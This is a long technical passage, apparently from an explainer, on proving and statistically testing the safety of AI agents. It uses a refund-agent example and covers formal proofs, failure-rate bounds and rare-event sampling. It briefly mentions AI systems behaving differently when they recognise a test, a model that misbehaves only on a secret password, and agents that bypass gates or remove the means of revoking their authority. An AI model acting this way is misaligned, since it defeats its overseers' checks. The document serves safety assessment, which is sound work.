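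A *Markov decision process* can also include customers' choices without assigning them probabilities. The checker then computes the worst case over everything customers might do. If a customer can keep the agent trying indefinitely, the probability q that an unapproved request eventually succeeds satisfies q = 0.01 + 0.99q, so q = 1 and the worst case is 1,000 violations a month. If the shop ends the conversation after three requests, q is at most 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the worst case falls to about 30 a month. This is a good reason to limit retries, and testing each request separately would not have revealed it.

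Software can solve such equations for millions of states. But the answers are only as accurate as the probabilities in the table, and someone had to estimate the 0.79. The model also assumes that the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each request, no matter how many times the customer tries. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of work on language-model agents.

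### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using this approach for AI systems in general, including very powerful ones. In their design, a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit. They argue that testing cannot provide comparable assurance, partly because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

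The proposal ranks world models by the safety they would offer. A black-box simulator is near the bottom, causal models that experts have audited are in the middle, and models derived soundly from the laws of physics are near the top. The highest level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. R1 comes close to the highest level if a payment gate enforces it, but R3 needs a model of customers and broken vases.

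One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof that the system stays inside its envelope in the model means it does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but it weakens quickly as n grows. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, it is about 37%.

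They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, along one path, while a safety proof must cover every path. A model inside a powerful AI system might also be accurate but impossible for people to audit. Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which is an advantage even though those assumptions can still be false.

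Because nobody can model human behaviour precisely, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. The Markov decision process above does this with its persistent customer. A wider set makes the conclusion safer but leaves fewer useful actions that the system can prove acceptable.

Progress so far is mostly on the components. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety as a research direction but noted that sound models of the world "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes verifiable, learned world models as a vision, but cites early results in which researchers could measure a model's error. The braking study demonstrates such a model for one camera and one manoeuvre. In 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no system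 that gave formal guarantees for whole tasks performed by agents built on language models.

### Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

If several models fit the evidence, a proof based on the wrong one is of little use. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore keep many theories of the world and give each a *posterior*, its probability given the data so far. They then look for a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true.

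Suppose the refund agent is considering an action, and three theories about the customer began with equal probability:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| Confused customer | 0.25 | 2% |
| Fraudster | 0.05 | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.6%, so a shop that accepts risks up to 5% would go ahead. But if the customer is a fraudster, the risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues instead bound the risk by the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more likely theories. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every moment, even if the kind of data changes over time. For 95% confidence here,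 α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The fraudster theory then still counts as plausible, so the bound is 60% and the agent must not act.

The method is safe but conservative, and it becomes more conservative as the number of theories grows. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and an overly large reward caused an explosion. The 1,024 possible strings were equally likely, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, but as α approached one it rejected few, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, which has no such guarantee.

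The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved this for the real world, where computing the posteriors would require approximations that an agent might learn to exploit. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails.

### Building a proof from parts

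A whole service is usually too large to verify at once. *Compositional verification* gives each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it promises in return. For R1, the contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | Only managers can log in as managers | It records an approval only when a manager gives one |
| Payment gate | Every approval on file comes from the order system | It signs no payment above $100 without an earlier approval for that order |
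| Payment tool | Only the gate can produce the gate's signature | It pays only signed requests, in the signed amount |

Each assumption must follow from another component's promise or from a separately checked fact. The promises together then imply R1. The table omits the language model because the proof needs no assumption about it.

Gopinath proved a rule that extends this kind of reasoning to hierarchies of any depth, and the proof has been checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. Every component has a condition it must always meet and a vote on changes that affect it. A parent accepts a joint change only if all its children agree and its own condition on the change holds. It may also let one child act alone. The designer proves that each bottom-level component keeps its condition and fits its specification. For each parent, the designer uses only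 the specifications of its immediate children to prove that the parent's own condition still holds after every permitted change. By the rule, the whole hierarchy then meets the specification at the top.

R2 shows why the parent needs a condition of its own. The agent and the clerks can each pay out less than $6,000 a day and still exceed $10,000 together, so the parent has to check the total even when only one of them is paying. In one of Gopinath's examples, two AI agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor signs only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2, which the supervisor signs. The second, now allowed to act alone, spends 6. The total of 8 is within the budget, which the proof covers, but the supervisor signed only for the first 2 and would never have signed for 8.

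The safety theorem for such teams holds for any agents, provided that every change they commit goes through the specified gate. It does not prove that a deployed agent cannot bypass the gate, or that the agents ever finish anything.

### What a proof can cover when the agent may do anything

Foster was concerned that a proof about an agent that invents its own plans may be intractable or vacuous. The shop can keep the proof tractable by assuming nothing about the agent except which tools it can call. R1 is then false without a gate, because the agent might pay $150 at any time. Adding the gate makes R1 true, but the same proof would work if a random number generator chose the payments. The proof is still useful to the shop, which wants to avoid unapproved refunds and can do so without knowing how the agent makes decisions.

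R3 can't be proved this way. An agent that can do anything can refuse every claim, and a gate could overrule its refusals only if it had a way to check which claims were valid. Proving R3 would require a model of how the agent judges claims, and no such model exists for a language model. The shop will have to measure the refusal rate instead.

A proof is also vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Gopinath's example assumes both that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority and that the agent may remove every means of revoking it. A proof checker would accept conclusions drawn from these assumptions, although no real system could satisfy both. One safeguard is to construct an example that meets all the assumptions.

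A consistent model may still leave something out. Suppose in March the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit. The proof of R1 concerns `pay` events, and store credit doesn't create any, so the proof remains valid while the agent hands out $500 vouchers. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, so someone has to compare the model with the list of tools the agent can use, and do it again whenever that list changes.

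## How many failure-free runs a safety claim needs

Without a proof, the shop can run the agent many times and count violations. Suppose it checks R1, the rule on approvals, in N test conversations and finds no violations. This makes a high violation rate implausible, though rare violations are still possible. A short calculation shows how high a rate remains plausible.

### What a clean record rules out

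If the violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all N go well is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. To claim at most 1 violation in 100,000 conversations, the shop needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 = 299,572 failure-free runs, or about 300,000.

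The 95% means that if the agent's true failure rate is above 1 in 100,000, this test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is good enough, which also depends on what the shop believed before the test.

Good agents can fail the test too. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the claim, has only a 74% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a violation. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 1 in 5.8 million.

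Stronger claims soon become impractical. For a clean month to be likely, the failure rate must be as low as about 1 in 20 million conversations, and showing that takes 58 million clean conversations, nearly five years of the shop's business. R2, the daily limit on refunds, is harder to verify because each day supplies only one trace. Thirty clean days show only that the shop breaks the limit on at most 9.5% of days. Showing that it does so on at most one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years.

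All this assumes that the checker detects every violation. If it catches only 80% of them, 300,000 clean verdicts support an upper limit on the violation rate of 1.25 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

### When some runs fail

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* extends the same idea to a record with k violations. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations in N runs is 5%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to decide whether to accept control software whose supplier keeps the internals secret. They compute it as a percentile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, a standard function in statistical software. For rare violations it comes to:

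| Violations seen | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to claim 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0/N | 1.70 million |

The more familiar "plus or minus" formula, which assumes a bell curve, is unsafe here because it gives an upper limit of exactly zero whenever there are no violations, even after only ten runs. GS and colleagues reject it because its limits are wrong far more often than their stated error rate when the true violation rate is close to zero.

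The shop must also choose N before it starts. Suppose it plans 300,000 runs, sees a violation, and extends the test to 474,000, ready to extend it again after the next violation. A bad agent then gets several chances to pass, and the risk of a wrong pass rises above 5%. Other bounds allow continuous checking but require more runs. If the shop repairs the agent after a violation, it must restart the count from zero because the repaired agent is a new system.

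### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, a failure occurs on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

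Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six experimental programs. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle few inputs and are quick to test. If the software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. Refund agents are closer to this case than flight software is, since the shop can run thousands of test conversations at once. The shop still needs realistic conversations and a way to judge each result, and Butler and Finelli note that judging often takes longer than the run itself.

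If someone with no initial opinion about a system's failure rate sees it run without failure for a time t₀, they should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running without failure for a further time t, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. After one month without failure, the probability of another is therefore 1/2, and the probability of a further year without failure is 1/13.

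A good development process adds less confidence than one might hope. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n projects so far, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed too. Ten successes in ten projects give about 92%, far below the confidence that flight software requires. Still, Littlewood and Strigini don't regard the aviation targets as excessive. A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

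Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take 12.5 years. If the cars do cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

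Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, but this depends on the kind of harm. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles of human driving, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which a commercial fleet can cover. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but no developer would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years.

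### Counting what the assessor already believes

An engineer who has proved that the payment gate blocks unapproved refunds already has an opinion about R1 before testing starts. Bayesian statistics can take that opinion into account. The assessor writes down a *prior*, which gives each possible violation rate a probability, and updates it with the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, though, and a careless choice may make the system look safer than it is.

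Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a way around this problem, now known as *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. A typical belief is "I am 75% sure that the violation rate is at most 1 in a million." Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state several ranges for the violation rate, each with its own probability. The assessor may also assign some probability to the system having no faults, which is reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for driving software.

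Suppose the shop wants to claim a violation rate of at most b = 1 in 100,000, and is already confident to degree θ that the rate is at most ε = 1 in a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above b. After n clean runs, the confidence in the claim is then at least:

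θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives the number of clean runs the shop needs:

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 75% | 205,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary test needs 300,000 failure-free runs. A 75% prior belief that the agent meets the requirement reduces that number by about a third. A 50% belief doesn't reduce it at all, because the method assigns the other 50% of the probability to the agent only just failing the requirement.

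The last row illustrates the main objection, that the confidence comes from the prior rather than the testing. An assessor who starts out 95% sure doesn't need to test anything. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must more or less have believed it at the outset.

In its defence, the method at least makes the belief visible, so a sceptic can put a lower θ into the formula and see what changes. Whether the saving is legitimate depends on where θ comes from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that prior knowledge can help substantially with driverless cars if their design justifies strong expectations of safety before road tests. A proof about the payment gate is evidence of this kind for R1. The shop has nothing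 comparable for R3, the limit on refusing valid claims, so it should probably plan for the full test.

Salako and Muhammad describe conservatism here as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The formula above also assumes that the runs are independent.

### Tasks that take several steps

Some violations happen only if several steps all succeed. To steal a refund, a fraudster might have to get the agent to reveal an order number, accept a false identity, change the payout card and then pay. Complete thefts would be rare in testing, so a tester might test each step separately, starting as if the earlier steps had already succeeded.

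*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this method for AI agents that might complete dangerous tasks. A "clean sheet" is a record in which every try at every step failed. The paper examines what such a record shows about a campaign of B attempts, each a single try at one step.

The answer depends on what a failed attempt costs. Under *full reset*, any failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, so the theft needs four successes in a row. That sequence can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, or any later one up to B, which makes B − 3 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, the product of the success probabilities of the four steps. Adding them up gives:

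P(theft) ≤ (B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄

Under *full retention*, the fraudster keeps all progress, perhaps because a changed payout card stays changed. The four successes can then fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the number of ways to place them is much larger:

P(theft) ≤ [B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24] · p₁p₂p₃p₄

Between these extremes, checkpoints divide the task into segments by saving progress after some steps. With k steps in s segments, the multiplier is the number of ways to choose s items from B − k + s.

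Suppose each of the four steps has been tried ten times without success. At 97.5% confidence, we can rule out any set of success probabilities that would make forty failures less than 2.5% likely. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four probabilities is largest when they are all equal, at 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. The product is then about 1 in 16,600.

If the shop accepts a 1 in 100 risk of theft over the whole campaign, then under full reset B − 3 can be at most 166, so the record covers up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185, apparently because failed sequences use up attempts. Under full retention, the simple bound allows nine attempts and an exact calculation allows ten.

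The forty failures come from a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues gave two early Gemini models ten tries at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record to show how much its interpretation depends on the reset rule. They draw no conclusion about the models.

The difference grows with the length of the campaign. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, a tester needs about 1,200 failed tries under full reset and 16 million under full retention. The shop could therefore greatly reduce the testing it needs by changing the design so that a refusal ends the session and undoes everything the customer changed.

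The bounds require that a step is never easier in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this assumption, which would fail if a fraudster learned from each refusal or found a way to skip a step.

### Failures that arrive together

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how a hidden common cause invalidates such bounds. Suppose a task has two steps and the attacker keeps any progress. Attempts succeed only in the 1% of campaigns where a faulty setting lets everything through. Testing each step in fresh campaigns therefore gives a 1% success rate for both. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

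Clean runs are also weaker evidence when a common cause can make many of them fail together. Suppose the agent's behaviour towards R1 depends entirely on a configuration file that changes every night. On a bad day every conversation with an unapproved request goes wrong, and on a good day none does. If the shop spreads 300,000 test runs over 30 days, it has only 30 independent observations, and a clean record puts the upper limit on the share of bad days at 9.5%. If it does all the runs in one day, it has one observation, and the upper limit is 95%.

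Engineers have often combined imperfect parts into a reliable whole by assuming that the parts fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million and the majority decides, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same probably applies when one language model checks another's work.

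Testing the parts separately can't show how often they fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure, although the system is about a thousand times less reliable than the calculation suggests. The only safe course is to measure joint failures directly, which takes as many runs as testing any other system to the same level of reliability. The shop would therefore have to test the model and its filter together.

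Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that runs are independent. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, and let the assessor state how likely it is that failures cluster. In the worst case, a system whose failures cluster either always fails or never fails, so a long clean record is no evidence against clustering.

To see the effect, take the shop with a 75% prior belief and add a 5% belief that the agent has an unacceptable violation rate with failures that cluster. Their worst-case prior then gives:

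| Clean runs | Confidence if runs are surely independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 97.8% | 90% |
| 1 million | 99.99% | 85% |
| 3 million | almost 100% | 43% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% and never reaches 95%. It then falls because even a good agent, with a violation rate of 1 in a million, should have failed by then, so the perfect record begins to look suspicious. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that were too easy and a checker that missed failures as two ordinary explanations.

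Confidence falls partly because the method pessimistically assumes that a good agent's failure rate is never below 1 in a million. If the 75% belief were instead that the agent has no faults at all, confidence would level off at about 94%. But in both cases, more runs of the same kind would not remove the doubt. The shop would do better to test the checker with planted violations or vary the test conditions.

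### Repeating one prompt or trying new situations

Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a tester can easily take 300,000 samples from one test conversation. If none of them fails, the 3/N limit is valid, but only for that conversation, not for a customer with a different order or argument.

Most tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shop writes 1,000 conversations and runs each one 300 times, again with no violations in the 300,000 runs. If 1 in 500 real situations always causes a violation, there is a 13.5% chance that the 1,000 conversations include none of them (0.998 to the power of 1,000). The shop would then claim a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 500. Without further assumptions, the test supports only a limit based on the number of situations, which is 3 in 1,000.

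Suppose a tester runs m situations r times each, and p(s) is the violation rate in situation s. The chance of a clean record is the average of (1 − p(s))ʳ over all situations, raised to the power m. The zero-failure formula instead uses (1 − p)ᵐʳ, where p is the overall violation rate. The true chance is never smaller than this, and it is larger whenever r is above 1 and situations differ in risk, which makes the formula's limit on the violation rate too low. Running each situation only once avoids the problem, provided each situation is a fresh draw from the operating distribution. GS and colleagues follow this rule by drawing a new starting state for every test episode. Simulated customers also need to be fresh draws, but a language model that plays 300,000 customers from one set of instructions may keep repeating the same few stories.

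Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is the right test when customers can send the same request many times. Suppose one unusual wording gets an unapproved refund once in 10,000 tries. If hardly anyone uses that wording, it barely affects the overall violation rate, but a fraudster whose script sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

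## Sampling failures too rare to meet by chance

A clean test record gives only an upper limit on the violation rate. To measure the rate to within about 10%, a tester needs to see roughly 100 violations, because a count of k rare events has a relative error of about 1/√k. If the shop's agent breaks R1, the rule on approvals, in 1 conversation in a million, seeing that many violations takes about 100 million conversations. Statisticians have long used methods that make failures more common in the test and then correct the estimate to account for the change. These methods need far fewer trials.

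### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Testers often search for failures directly. One well-known method is *adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A learning algorithm controls everything uncertain in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the other pilot's manoeuvres. It is rewarded for reaching a collision and penalised for improbable choices, so it looks for the most likely route to a collision.

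Such a search gives engineers something to fix, but it doesn't measure how often collisions happen. Suppose there are 10,000 routes to a collision, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The collision rate is then 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times the probability of any single route. To measure the rate, a tester has to account for all the routes.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws test runs from a distribution in which failures are more common, and gives each run a weight that undoes the change. Let p(x) be the probability of run x in the operating distribution, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) = 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Then:

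violation rate = average over test runs of f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

A run that is 500 times more common in the test than in real use therefore counts as 1/500 of a run. The estimate is exactly right on average, as long as every violation possible in real use is also possible in the test.

Suppose the customer claims in 1 conversation in 1,000 that a manager has already approved the refund, and the agent gives in to 1 in 1,000 of these customers. The violation rate is then 1 in a million. The shop runs 200,000 test conversations, half with such customers and half from the ordinary mix. It finds about 100 violations, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or 1 in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 500 times as many conversations for the same precision.

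The perfect test distribution would contain only violations, in the same proportions as in real use. Every run's weight would then equal the violation rate, so a single run would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing that rate. With an imperfect distribution, the estimate varies between tests, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits this variance into two parts. One is large when violations are still scarce in the test, and the other is large when the test over-represents some kinds of violation relative to real use. Reducing the first part often increases the second, because the easiest way to produce more violations is to repeat the kind already found.

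### Multilevel splitting

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare near-misses. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing. A natural choice is the robustness of a rule, such as the driverless taxi's smallest margin over its 2-metre limit during a trip. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate N trips and compute the score of each.
2. Set a level that separates the worst tenth of the trips from the rest, and discard the rest.
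3. Copy the surviving trips until there are N again. Make small random changes to each copy, such as a pedestrian stepping out slightly earlier. Reject any change that takes the trip back above the level, and accept the others at rates that keep likely trips common and unlikely ones rare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches failure, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

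If a crash has a probability of 1 in a million, six levels that each keep one tenth of the trips are enough, since 0.1⁶ is 1 in a million. With N trips per level, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N to the squared relative error, so six levels add 54/N. A relative error of 10% requires 54/N = 0.01, so N is 5,400 and the six levels take 32,400 trips, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

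This calculation assumes that after step 3 the N trips are independent draws from all trips beyond the level. In practice they begin as copies of a few survivors, and it may take many small changes, each with its own simulation, before they are close to independent. The score must also identify dangerous trips early. If most crashes happen on trips that look perfectly safe until the last second, the algorithm will discard those trips at the first level.

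### Estimates that come out too low

Suppose the shop's agent has a second weakness that nobody has noticed. In 1 conversation in 10,000, a customer asks for the refund on a gift card, and the agent skips the approval in 5% of these cases. This adds 5 violations per million conversations, so the true rate is 6 per million.

Gift-card requests appear only in the half of the test drawn from the ordinary mix. The expected number of gift-card violations there is 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or 0.5, so the shop has a 61% chance of seeing none. In that case it would report 1 in a million, give or take 10%, which is a sixth of the true rate. If it saw one gift-card violation, the weight of 2 would raise the estimate to 11 in a million. The method is right on average only because occasional large overestimates balance many underestimates.

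The shop would see no warning of the first case in its own data. A common check is the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few runs carry most of the weight. Yang and colleagues point out that it can stay high while the test misses a class of failures, because nobody has drawn the runs whose large weights would lower it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows some of this underestimation. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces toxic text, then reused the same samples with broader definitions of "toxic". Two methods that steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates within 8% of the reference rate for that definition. Under the broadest definition, their estimates were about 60% too low, because the steered model rarely wrote the newly included stories. Methods that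 sampled from the unaltered model lost much less accuracy.

Testers can guard against this by drawing part of the test from the ordinary mix, as the shop did, and reporting a separate limit for failures outside the targeted group. If 100,000 ordinary conversations contain no such failure, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 3 in 100,000. That is the same limit plain sampling gives, and it is 30 times the shop's estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed only for the kinds of failure the tester has thought to look for.

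A better limit on the failure rate requires an assumption about where failures can occur. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that danger changes in only one direction as each measured quantity increases. If a taxi copes when the car ahead brakes hard at 20 metres, it also copes with gentler braking or a larger gap, so each safe test rules out failures in milder situations. A neural network learns the boundary of the remaining region, erring towards making it too large. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of that enlarged region, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The assumption is often reasonable for distances and speeds, but customers' messages have no such order.

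### Driving simulators and real roads

Importance sampling suits driving because crashes can be simulated without hurting anyone. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues learned a model of human drivers from highway recordings, then adjusted it step by step to produce more dangerous traffic. They estimated the rate of dangerous events 2 to 20 times faster than with plain sampling. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha then tested Comma AI's OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, without using its internals.

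These methods reduce the error due to chance, but they still estimate the crash rate in the simulator, and a small modelling error can matter a lot for rare events. Suppose stopping distances follow a bell curve and the taxi crashes when one exceeds the average by 4.75 standard deviations, which happens once in a million stops. If real stopping distances vary 10% more than simulated ones, that threshold is only 4.32 real standard deviations above average, and the crash rate is about 8 in a million. The difference would be hard to notice in ordinary trips, because the share of stops more than two simulated standard deviations above average would rise only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

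Searching for rare failures can make this problem worse, because it leads the simulator into situations its builders had little data on. Some of the crashes it finds will be artefacts, such as one involving a pedestrian who accelerates impossibly fast. Re-enacting a sample of the crashes on a test track would expose the artefacts, but it would not reveal real crashes that the simulator cannot produce. More simulated trips would not help with either problem, so past a certain point the money is better spent measuring how real brakes and pedestrians behave.

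For the shop's agent, the tester can run the real language model with a copy of the payment system and needs to simulate only the customers.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Wu and Hilton (2024), researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, used this to study rare behaviour in a setting simple enough to check. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they fed random text to three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would rank a given token first. They obtained reference answers from 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for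 plain sampling to be likely to find the token ranked first even once.

They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely, with *activation extrapolation*. The second method records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the token. The better version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real inputs into 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

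Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But Wu and Hilton describe a case where it would fail completely. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result. Importance sampling would therefore never find such an input and would give an estimate of zero, although the probability is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ if the function is treated as random. A model that misbehaved only when given a secret password would pose a similar problem. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that can estimate the probability of a failure without first finding one.

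Wu and Hilton's comparison also depends on how they score the estimates. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which makes sense if missed dangers are worse than false alarms. However, the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and importance sampling often returned zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not know in practice.

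Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this penalty with one that stays finite at zero and can be adjusted to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. They also applied multilevel splitting to the same models and range of rates. Their method works on activations and scores them by the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, it did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate.

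That tendency is useful for a cautious launch decision, but it is not guaranteed to hold for another model, so it can't replace a confidence bound. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. The activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any real text. The errors of the two activation methods were also large, varying from token to token with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. The reference answers are also uncertain at the lowest rates, since a rate of 1 in a billion gives only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs.

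### Rare outputs from one prompt

A deployed model usually chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each prompt has some probability of producing a violation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

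Importance sampling is convenient here because the tester can compute the exact probability of any answer, and so its exact weight. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a fixed vector that discourages refusals. They sampled from a blend of this version and the original to keep the weights from growing too large. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates of about 1 in 10,000.

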